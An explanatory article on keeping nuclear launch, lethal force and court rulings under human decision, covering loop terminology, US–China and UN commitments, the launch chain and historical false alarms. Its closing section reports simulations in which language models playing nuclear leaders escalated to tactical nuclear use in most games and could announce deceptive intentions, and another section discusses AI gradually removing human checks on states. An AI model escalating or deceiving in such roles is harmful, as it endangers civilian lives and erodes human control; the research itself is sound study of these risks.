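# Reserving decisions for humans: nuclear launch, lethal force and court rulings

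## What it means to reserve a decision for humans

A human reservation is a rule or pledge that a person, not an AI system, must make a particular decision. Most proposals concern nuclear launches, the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons, or court rulings. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. In courts, the usual worry is the risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date.

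Some of these proposals have become commitments, meaning that a government, a court or a group of states has formally adopted or publicly affirmed the reservation, with or without legal force. Others have stalled for years. The wording alone does not explain the difference, because "the decision" in such a pledge is rarely a single event. AI mostly supports the decision by supplying warnings, scores, target lists or drafts to a person who then decides. A government can therefore keep the literal terms of its pledge while machines do nearly all the work that precedes the person's approval.

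### The steps of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that a machine can take over from people into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Grave public decisions need a slightly finer division. Selecting an action is better split into recommending and choosing, because software can write every recommendation while a person still makes every choice. Somebody may also review the outcome. That gives six steps: gather information, assess it, recommend, choose, carry out, and review.

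In a missile warning, satellites and radars gather the signals, and AI could help to assess whether they show an attack or rank the possible responses. A head of state then chooses a response, and crews carry out the order. Any review comes too late to help anyone. The simplest reservation keeps only the choice for humans, but a government can also reserve steps before and after it. For example, a 2024 White House framework, quoted in *The End of the Loop* by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), bars agencies from using AI to remove the human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use.

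In a drone strike, cameras gather images, recognition software identifies a truck as a missile launcher, and a program adds the truck to a target list with a suggested munition. An officer approves, the drone attacks, and analysts later examine the damage. The debate over autonomous weapons has settled on two functions, selecting targets and engaging them. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay published by the European Society of International Law, the US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross each count a weapon as autonomous if it can do both without human intervention. A rule that reserves weapons decisions for humans therefore covers the choice of target and the start of the attack, but mostly not the earlier steps.

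In a bail hearing, an algorithm turns the defendant's record, drawn from a database, into a risk score, and the software may also recommend release or detention. The ruling itself is reserved for the judge. Officers carry it out, and a higher court can review it. An appeal offers a real chance to correct the decision, which the missile crew and the drone's target do not have. The chance to appeal may be part of why courts have let algorithms inform the decision so directly.

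Even when a decision is reserved for a person, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" (Parasuraman and colleagues). For example, a judge who used to read a case file now reads a score first and then perhaps the file. This can go wrong in two ways. Nominal approval is formal sign-off by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise, such as an officer with a few seconds for each target. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should lead one to reject it, and it can affect people even when they have enough time. Giving people more time and information is a sensible remedy for nominal approval but may do little to correct automation bias.

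### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", a metaphor from control engineering. DiNapoli finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, applied the terms to weapons in 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human input or interaction.

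An older engineering scale by Sheridan and Verplank makes the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" sharper. In the version on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, a computer at level five chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At level six, it performs the action unless the human disapproves. If the operator does nothing, an attack does not happen at level five (in the loop) but goes ahead at level six (on the loop). An operator on the loop who is distracted or overloaded has therefore in effect authorised every attack the system chooses.

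Some US officials have argued for a less direct human role. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act "at the speed of relevance". Four years later Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision.

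The terms are also ambiguous, because they depend on what counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the intercept. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to fire, but not if it is the guidance to the target.

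DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in a car's adaptive cruise control and wants the Defense Department to drop the vocabulary. His most telling complaint is that "in the loop" sets no threshold for what the human must contribute. An officer who taps a button when a prompt appears is in the loop, and so is one who has studied the target for a week. The phrase also draws attention away from the people who designed the system and set its limits. DiNapoli prefers "meaningful human control", a standard favoured by campaigners and many states, which requires people to keep real control over each attack. Much of the difficulty then lies in defining "meaningful", but the standard addresses the quality of the control, while the loop terms describe only the human's position. He allows that the loop terms may suit isolated, well-defined decisions, and an order to launch nuclear weapons seems closer to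 that description than a long campaign of drone strikes.

### How strong a commitment is

Two governments can adopt the same words and bind themselves to very different degrees, depending on the form of the commitment. For nuclear launch and lethal force, the forms range from a leader's statement, which binds least, to a treaty, which binds most. For courts, they range from guidance to a constitutional ruling.

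| Domain | Commitment | Who makes it | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Leader's statement | One or more heads of state or government | A later statement, or neglect |
| Military | National policy | The executive, by directive or framework | The same executive or its successor, without a vote |
| Military | Statute | The legislature | A new vote |
| Military | Treaty | The states that join it | Withdrawal or expiry |
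| Courts | Guidance | Senior judges or a judicial body | A revised text, or judges who disregard it |
| Courts | Court rule | A court with rule-making power | An amendment |
| Courts | Statute | The legislature | A new vote |
| Courts | Constitutional ruling | A court that interprets the constitution | A later ruling or a constitutional amendment |

A rule is binding if breaking it has legal consequences. Binding rules begin with statutes for the military and with court rules for the courts.

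Summit diplomacy in Shenzhen in November 2026 gave two examples of the lowest rung. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia declared that nuclear war must never be fought, and Vladimir Putin remarked that the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also reached an understanding on military AI, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described in a television interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read literally, the first version would cover decisions about individual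 targets, while the second would allow minor operations without human involvement, so a statute's drafters would have had to choose between them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

Even binding treaties can lapse, however. New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, treats a return to treaty-based arms control as unlikely now that there are three nuclear "peers". It attributes modest progress in reducing nuclear risk to looser cooperation prompted by concern about AI.

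### Reasons for keeping the decision human

People who support reserving the same decision for humans often have different reasons, and the differences matter because only some of those reasons would still apply if machines improved.

The most familiar reason to reserve a decision for humans is fear of catastrophic or irreversible error. A mistaken launch could kill millions before anyone found the fault, and nobody can undo a mistaken strike. A higher court can reverse a ruling, but it cannot give back months spent in jail. Scale is a further worry, because a flaw in widely used software recurs wherever the software runs, whereas officers and judges err one at a time. But this argument depends on machines being less reliable than people, or failing in ways that people would catch, so it weakens as machines improve.

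Accountability is a stronger reason to reserve a decision for humans, since only people can be punished by a court or voted out of office. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini list responsibility as one of the grounds for human control, along with human dignity and the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm proportionate and take precautions. They argue that these grounds all lead to the same specific duties, which people must keep for themselves. A legislature could address part of the concern by making the commander or the manufacturer liable for whatever the system does. There would then be someone to punish, but that person would not have made the decision.

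Liability rules do not answer the objection from dignity, which is that nobody should lose life or liberty to a process that cannot understand what it is taking. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the case against autonomous weapons from war to policing, on the grounds that human rights law also applies in peacetime and that police forces are likely to use such weapons. In court, the same objection is about legitimacy, because people accept even a harsh ruling partly because someone with public authority heard them and gave reasons. The objection would apply even to a machine that never erred, so test results cannot settle it, and it will do little to persuade people who do not share the intuition.

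*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a structural argument that does not depend on any single decision. It argues that states, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. A state's need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials may restrain it more than elections do. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, need their citizens less and become less responsive to them. AI could remove this dependence on people one function at a time, without a coup or a malfunctioning system, because states fear falling behind their rivals and administrations want to save money.

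In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a government cannot push its army and police too far, since they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and a single soldier can refuse an order. Automated forces weaken both checks. If AI took over much of the work of making, interpreting and enforcing the law, the law might become too complex for people to deal with directly. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine politicians who still formally decide but rely on AI for what to enact, how to word it and even what the current law is, so that human approval becomes nominal across a whole state.

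If they are right, the number of people in a position to refuse matters most. Very few people take part in a launch decision, while armies and court systems employ many thousands, so the structural argument supports reserving nuclear launch less strongly than reserving lethal force or court rulings. Kulveit and colleagues also do not expect reservations to last. They include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and countries that observe it risk losing ground to those that do not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That objection bears on how far the erosion would go, but less on the mechanism itself, since a state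 that automates half its police has already removed half the officers who could refuse.

### When a person would decide worse

All of this assumes that the person will do the reserved job tolerably well, but people tire, panic and hold prejudices. If a machine would make fewer mistakes, reserving the decision for a human harms people, such as civilians whom an exhausted officer misidentifies or defendants whom a judge jails for no good reason. Air and missile defence is the clearest case. By 2015 at least thirty countries had defensive systems with modes in which the machine fires under human supervision, because incoming rounds arrive too fast for a human to respond. Requiring a separate human command for each shot would let the rounds land. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a study of autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict, disputed Human Rights Watch's position.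 Even Kulveit and colleagues grant that a heavily automated state might have less crime and less petty corruption.

The strength of this objection depends on whether anyone can measure who decides better. Engineers can test interceptions by the hundred. Bail decisions provide one-sided evidence, because a court learns whether a released defendant came back but never what a detained one would have done. Nuclear launch has almost no track record, so the claim that a machine would choose better is nearly untestable, and the objection is weakest there. The comparison is also seldom between a person alone and a machine alone, because people usually decide with a machine's advice. They may adopt its errors through automation bias and make others of their own. This risk counts equally against carelessly reserving decisions for humans and carelessly automating them.

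Where a machine makes fewer mistakes than humans, the argument from error favors letting the machine decide. The arguments from dignity and from the structure of the state still favor reserving the decision for humans, but anyone who relies on them is accepting some extra mistakes and ought to be willing to say roughly how many.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and China affirmed human control over nuclear launch in 2024, and their presidents added a looser understanding on military AI in November 2026. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their November 2026 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate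 a treaty on these weapons because of US and Russian opposition, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Courts have mostly issued guidance that keeps judges responsible for their rulings but does not ban algorithmic input.

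## The agreements on human control of nuclear launch

Governments have used two main wordings to reserve nuclear decisions for humans. The wider wording covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, so it includes assessing a warning and the work of the crews who carry out the order. The narrower wording covers only the decision itself. The United States, Britain and France had adopted the wider wording by 2022. China accepted the narrower one in the statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024. The United States and China used vaguer language in 2026.

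### Western policy before Lima

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, the United States, Britain and France made a similar joint pledge to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats the French and British version, a promise of "human control and involvement" in these actions.

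"Informing" is the most demanding word. If software sorts radar signals and alerts a duty officer that forty missiles are on their way, that assessment informs the president's decision, so a person has to be involved in making it. But each government judges for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean much less than control.

In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced a bill to prohibit spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The bill did not pass. It would have had more force than a statement of policy, because officials may not lawfully spend money for a purpose Congress has forbidden.

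The administration tightened its own rules instead. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the White House framework of October 2024, which sorts uses of AI by risk. Agencies can seek a yearly waiver from the safeguards on "high-impact" uses, but not for prohibited uses, which include removing the human from nuclear decisions. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the administration's approach lacked transparency and independent oversight. He was speaking about national security in general, but the complaint applies especially to nuclear command, since outsiders see so little of it. The framework appeared less than two weeks before an election that Biden's party lost. The Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's main executive order on AI, though Liang thought some parts of the framework might survive.

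### The statement in Lima

Reaching an agreement with China took about a year. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to work together on AI safety and risk. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the United Nations. China still seemed unwilling to make a nuclear pledge. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a text that included the wider wording on nuclear weapons.

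Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, though it does not mention AI itself. In the next sentence, on military AI in general, the two leaders stressed only the need to weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". They therefore reserved only the nuclear decision for humans and left other military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, to each country's judgment.

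At a White House briefing in Lima, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in effect, why China had agreed in November to something close to what it had refused in September. Sullivan replied that there had been no such agreement at Woodside, that there was one now, and that the reporters could fill in the gaps. He referred them to Beijing for its reasons.

One plausible reason China joined the Lima statement but not the Seoul text is the difference in wording. The Seoul text covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision, and the Lima statement does not, so China could use AI for those actions and still keep the Lima pledge. The setting may also have mattered, because China made the Lima statement as one of two equals, whereas in Seoul it would have been endorsing a document that others had sponsored. Sullivan's answers do not establish which mattered more.

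Sullivan made modest claims for the agreement. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, which suggests that the pledge required neither side to give up much. He described a slower danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these areas. He distinguished this kind of risk reduction from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He declined to predict further steps and said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

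Even so, China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The statement takes up one sentence in the American summary of a wide-ranging meeting, but the General Assembly's 2025 resolution records it as an affirmation by both countries, so other governments treat it as a joint commitment.

### What Congress wrote into law

In December 2024, the U.S. Congress passed *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence* as section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. In the first of its two parts, Congress gives its opinion that AI could make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, improve planning, and help to model how weapons work. Congress adds that the government must take particular care not to put the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk.

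The second part states that, as a matter of policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress names three ways it might do so. AI could affect how weapons systems function, affect how crews confirm that a message comes from the command authorities, or erode "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Congress therefore wants a human in the loop when the military executes a launch order, not just supervising.

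In Lima, Biden and Xi reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, while Congress assumed the president would make that decision and protected the steps others take to carry out the order. Neither text requires a person to assess the warning the president acts on, and Congress listed early-warning networks among the areas where AI might help.

Congress used the words "should not" in the FY2025 NDAA provision on AI in nuclear command, and attached no penalty, spending ban or reporting duty. "Ensuring" is therefore too strong a word for what the provision does, though Encode, a campaign group that helped develop it, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it is "ensuring" that final authorisation stays under human control. Encode also calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command. It may well be the first in a statute, but the Nuclear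 Posture Review came two years earlier.

### The United Nations vote of 2025

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and take no part in talks between the United States and China, but they could vote on this resolution.

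The resolution's scope is much wider than Lima's. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that these systems are used to follow the situation, plan, make decisions, manage forces and execute commands. Applied strictly, the demand would cover nearly every step from the first radar signal to the launch. But it is also vague, because control over a system might mean a person at each step or merely someone who can switch it off. Mennesson and Harjani note that states have yet to settle how to define human control and what counts as oversight.

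In a second, more exact paragraph, the Assembly urged nuclear states to publish, if they had not already, policies under which systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to affirm those policies and put them into operation, and to tell other states voluntarily, within the limits of national security, how they were doing so. It also put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

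Of the nine nuclear states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Four of the nine had already promised human control in some form, so opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean supporting machine control. According to Mennesson and Harjani, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. They had a point, since the only benefits the text mentions are for disarmament and risk reduction, such as better verification. Congress, by contrast, had begun section 1638 with the military benefits. The three governments apparently wanted to reserve the launch decision for humans while staying free to use AI in other parts of nuclear command.

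The nuclear states' own wording from 2022 is nearly as broad as the resolution, so the resolution's breadth does not fully explain their votes. The Assembly added outside pressure to publish and explain their policies. Mennesson and Harjani infer that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, and that the nuclear states wanted to guard against this. This reading is reasonable, though it goes further than the reasons the governments gave.

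Russia objected to debating the matter in the General Assembly before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. By that reasoning, any nuclear state could delay the General Assembly debate by refusing to join those discussions. China's explanation for abstaining resembled those of the other recognised nuclear powers. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside command systems as well, and complained that it ignored differences in how nuclear states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

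On the same day, the Assembly voted on a more general resolution about military AI. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and five against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Britain and France did not oppose it, so their objection was specific to the nuclear text. The United States had supported a similar general resolution in 2024 but now opposed both. Klare reports that its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This suggests that Washington's opposition had at least as much to do with the UN's role in AI as with nuclear command.

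Speaking on the general resolution in the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of military AI and argued that AI in weapons systems can reduce errors and miscalculation. He was not discussing nuclear launch, but a government that expects AI to reduce miscalculation has less reason than others to keep it away from nuclear warnings. The Assembly's nuclear resolution cites affirmations of human control by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

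### Washington and Shenzhen in 2026

Donald Trump's administration returned to the subject with China in 2026. It prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that Xi had agreed to it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The preparations dealt mainly with accidents and incidents. Before Xi's state visit in September, Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where US officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents.

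*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes what each government published after the visit. The American fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese readout was less specific about mechanisms. It said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

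That last phrase resembles the Lima statement, as Lonergan notes, but it differs in what humans are supposed to control. In Lima, the two leaders said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese phrase of 2026 refers to control of AI itself, without naming any decision. It is broader and much harder to violate, because a government could say that it controls its AI while giving that AI almost any task. Lonergan also points out that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and classifies them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

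Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides' accounts of that meeting differ more. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent described an agreement. He ruled out any "major military operation" without a human, said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and listed the understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip. He added that competition over AI would not affect it.

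Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no agreement on human control of nuclear launch. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention a reply from Trump. It says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but does not use that wording for AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes contrasting approaches at the same talks, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

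These accounts can be reconciled. Trump may have agreed with Xi in person, and Chinese officials may have preferred to publish only their own leader's words. But the only public evidence for a specific pledge on military operations is one American cabinet member's statement, and no joint text has surfaced. The gap between the accounts is wider than in 2024, when the White House published the agreed sentence the same day.

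It is also unclear whether Trump and Xi reaffirmed the Lima agreement in Shenzhen. Neither Bessent's quoted remarks nor Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers a nuclear strike, which would be a major military operation on any reading, but its wording is weaker because a human can be "involved" in an operation without controlling the decision to begin it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish something clearer.

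### What is binding, and on whom

| Text | What it reserves for humans | Who made the commitment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | US administration | Policy only |
| Joint Western pledge, 2022 | Much the same | United States, Britain, France | Political |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Much the same | US president, for federal agencies | An internal order that a president can withdraw |
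| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China | Political |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Positive human actions in executing the president's decision | US Congress | Enacted, but only as a statement of policy |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems | General Assembly, without any nuclear state's vote | Not binding |
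| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Some human part in major military operations | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Political, with no published text |

None of these is fully binding. The White House framework comes closest because officials who ignored it would have to answer to their superiors, but it restrains agencies and not the president, who can change it. Section 1638 is part of a statute, but an official who let AI weaken a nuclear safeguard would go against the national policy it states without breaking any specific prohibition in the section. Congress can still cite it when questioning generals or drafting a stricter law. Neither government has cited a statute that binds China to what Xi affirmed in Lima, and the statement itself creates no obligation under international law.

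One existing treaty bans nuclear weapons altogether, which would settle the matter for any state that joined it. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's 75 parties ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by calling on nuclear states to ensure human control. They warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command and control, which Lima leaves out. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference.

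## Machine inputs to a human launch decision

A president who orders a nuclear launch in response to an incoming attack relies on information that machines and other people produced in the previous few minutes. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so the protection it offers depends on the rest of the launch chain. The American launch chain is the best documented.

### From sensor to launch

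Infrared satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, and ground radars pick them up later in flight. Warning crews then assess whether the signals show a real attack. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses the data. Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system.

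If the threat looks serious, the Pentagon's command centre calls senior officers and the president into a conference. An officer describes the response options, which planners prepared long before. The president picks one and reads out a code as proof of identity. The command centre transmits a short coded order, and crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers verify it and carry it out.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

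Of these steps, the Lima statement reserves only the president's choice for humans, and section 1638, the American statute, adds the crews' part. Only the 2022 Western wording can also cover the earlier steps, which are the sensors, the assessment and the list of options.

### How many minutes the leader has

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes 15 minutes or less. A satellite needs about a minute to detect a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, estimated that warning crews have about three minutes for a first assessment and that American silo missiles can leave about five minutes after the president's order. The conference at which the president is briefed has no fixed length, but two minutes is a reasonable allowance for assembling it and giving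 the briefing.

| Minutes | Silo missile, satellite warning only | Silo missile, president waits for radar | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Detection and assessment | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Conference and briefing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transmission and launch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 19 | 8 | 4 |

The middle case matters because ground radars see a missile from Russia only about halfway through its flight, and a careful president would want a second kind of sensor to confirm the first. These figures are generous because they assume that aides find the president at once and that American missiles need no extra time to get clear of the incoming warheads.

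In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), Ronald Reagan put the flight time of missiles from Soviet submarines off the East Coast at six to eight minutes. He complained of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen, but he would have had less, because detection and assessment would have taken about four minutes of the flight time.

This arithmetic applies to a president who wants to launch the silo missiles before the attack destroys them. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so a president could also retaliate later.

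### The false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command, the Pentagon and the bomber command showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alarm within minutes.

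In June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, this time in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip, which produced another alarm three days later. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recounts in *From the Shadows* (1996) that an aide called Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at night to report 200 missiles or more, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Accounts differ on whether these calls took place in 1979 or 1980.

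The Soviet case is better known. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because ground radars had not confirmed the launches, he did not trust the new system, and he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket plumes. How close this came to war is disputed. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack.

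In all three cases, the people who stopped the alarm were assessing a warning, and no head of state had to make a decision. (An alarm set off by a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 did reach Boris Yeltsin's launch briefcase, though it is disputed how seriously Russian officials took it.) The best evidence for keeping a human in the chain therefore comes from the assessment of warnings, a step the Lima statement leaves open. Those people were useful because they could compare the machine's conclusion with evidence from elsewhere. A handful of alarms that ended well are too few to show how often people would catch future false alarms.

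### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that killed its leaders before they could decide whether to retaliate. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. It can fire command rockets that broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving missiles. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

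In Hoffman's account, the General Staff first has to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then monitor for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, while the system checks whether its links to the leadership still work. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a few officers in a deep bunker can launch the command rockets. This account relies heavily on former Soviet insiders, and others have described a mode that needs nobody in the bunker. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known whether the system has an automatic mode today or uses AI.

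Even the version with officers in the bunker fits poorly with a pledge of human control, because the person who makes the final decision is a junior substitute for the leadership and knows little beyond the sensor readings. In the automatic version, a government could still claim that the person who switched the system on had made the decision. The Lima statement, which Russia has not joined, would not clearly exclude either version, because it does not specify which human must decide or when.

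### What commanders have said

American commanders want more AI in the earlier steps. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports limits on nuclear weapons, collected several of their statements in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they let it analyse and interpret "vast data streams".

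Correll did not specify which data. Strategic Command has other jobs, such as managing the military's use of the electromagnetic spectrum, so his remark does not establish that AI now assesses missile warnings. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll told the command's annual Deterrence Symposium the Pentagon is integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time as it modernises nuclear command, which leaves open how far the two efforts overlap.

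Correll's written answers to the Senate in 2025 are more specific about warning. He supported adding "non-traditional sensors" to the existing network, since real-time data from more sources could make warnings more accurate. He also agreed that the president should be the only person who can authorise or end the use of nuclear weapons. These positions are consistent with each other and with Lima, because the president would still make the decision, while relying increasingly on information supplied by software.

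### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they advise or play a leader in a nuclear crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a lie. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the player whose action it had changed.

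At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme moves. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The result is still relevant because a real launch decision has a deadline of a few minutes, and a model that looked restrained in tests without time pressure might not be restrained under it.

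In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much lower figures with a different design. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country in the leading role, added framing sentences and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2% of its answers.

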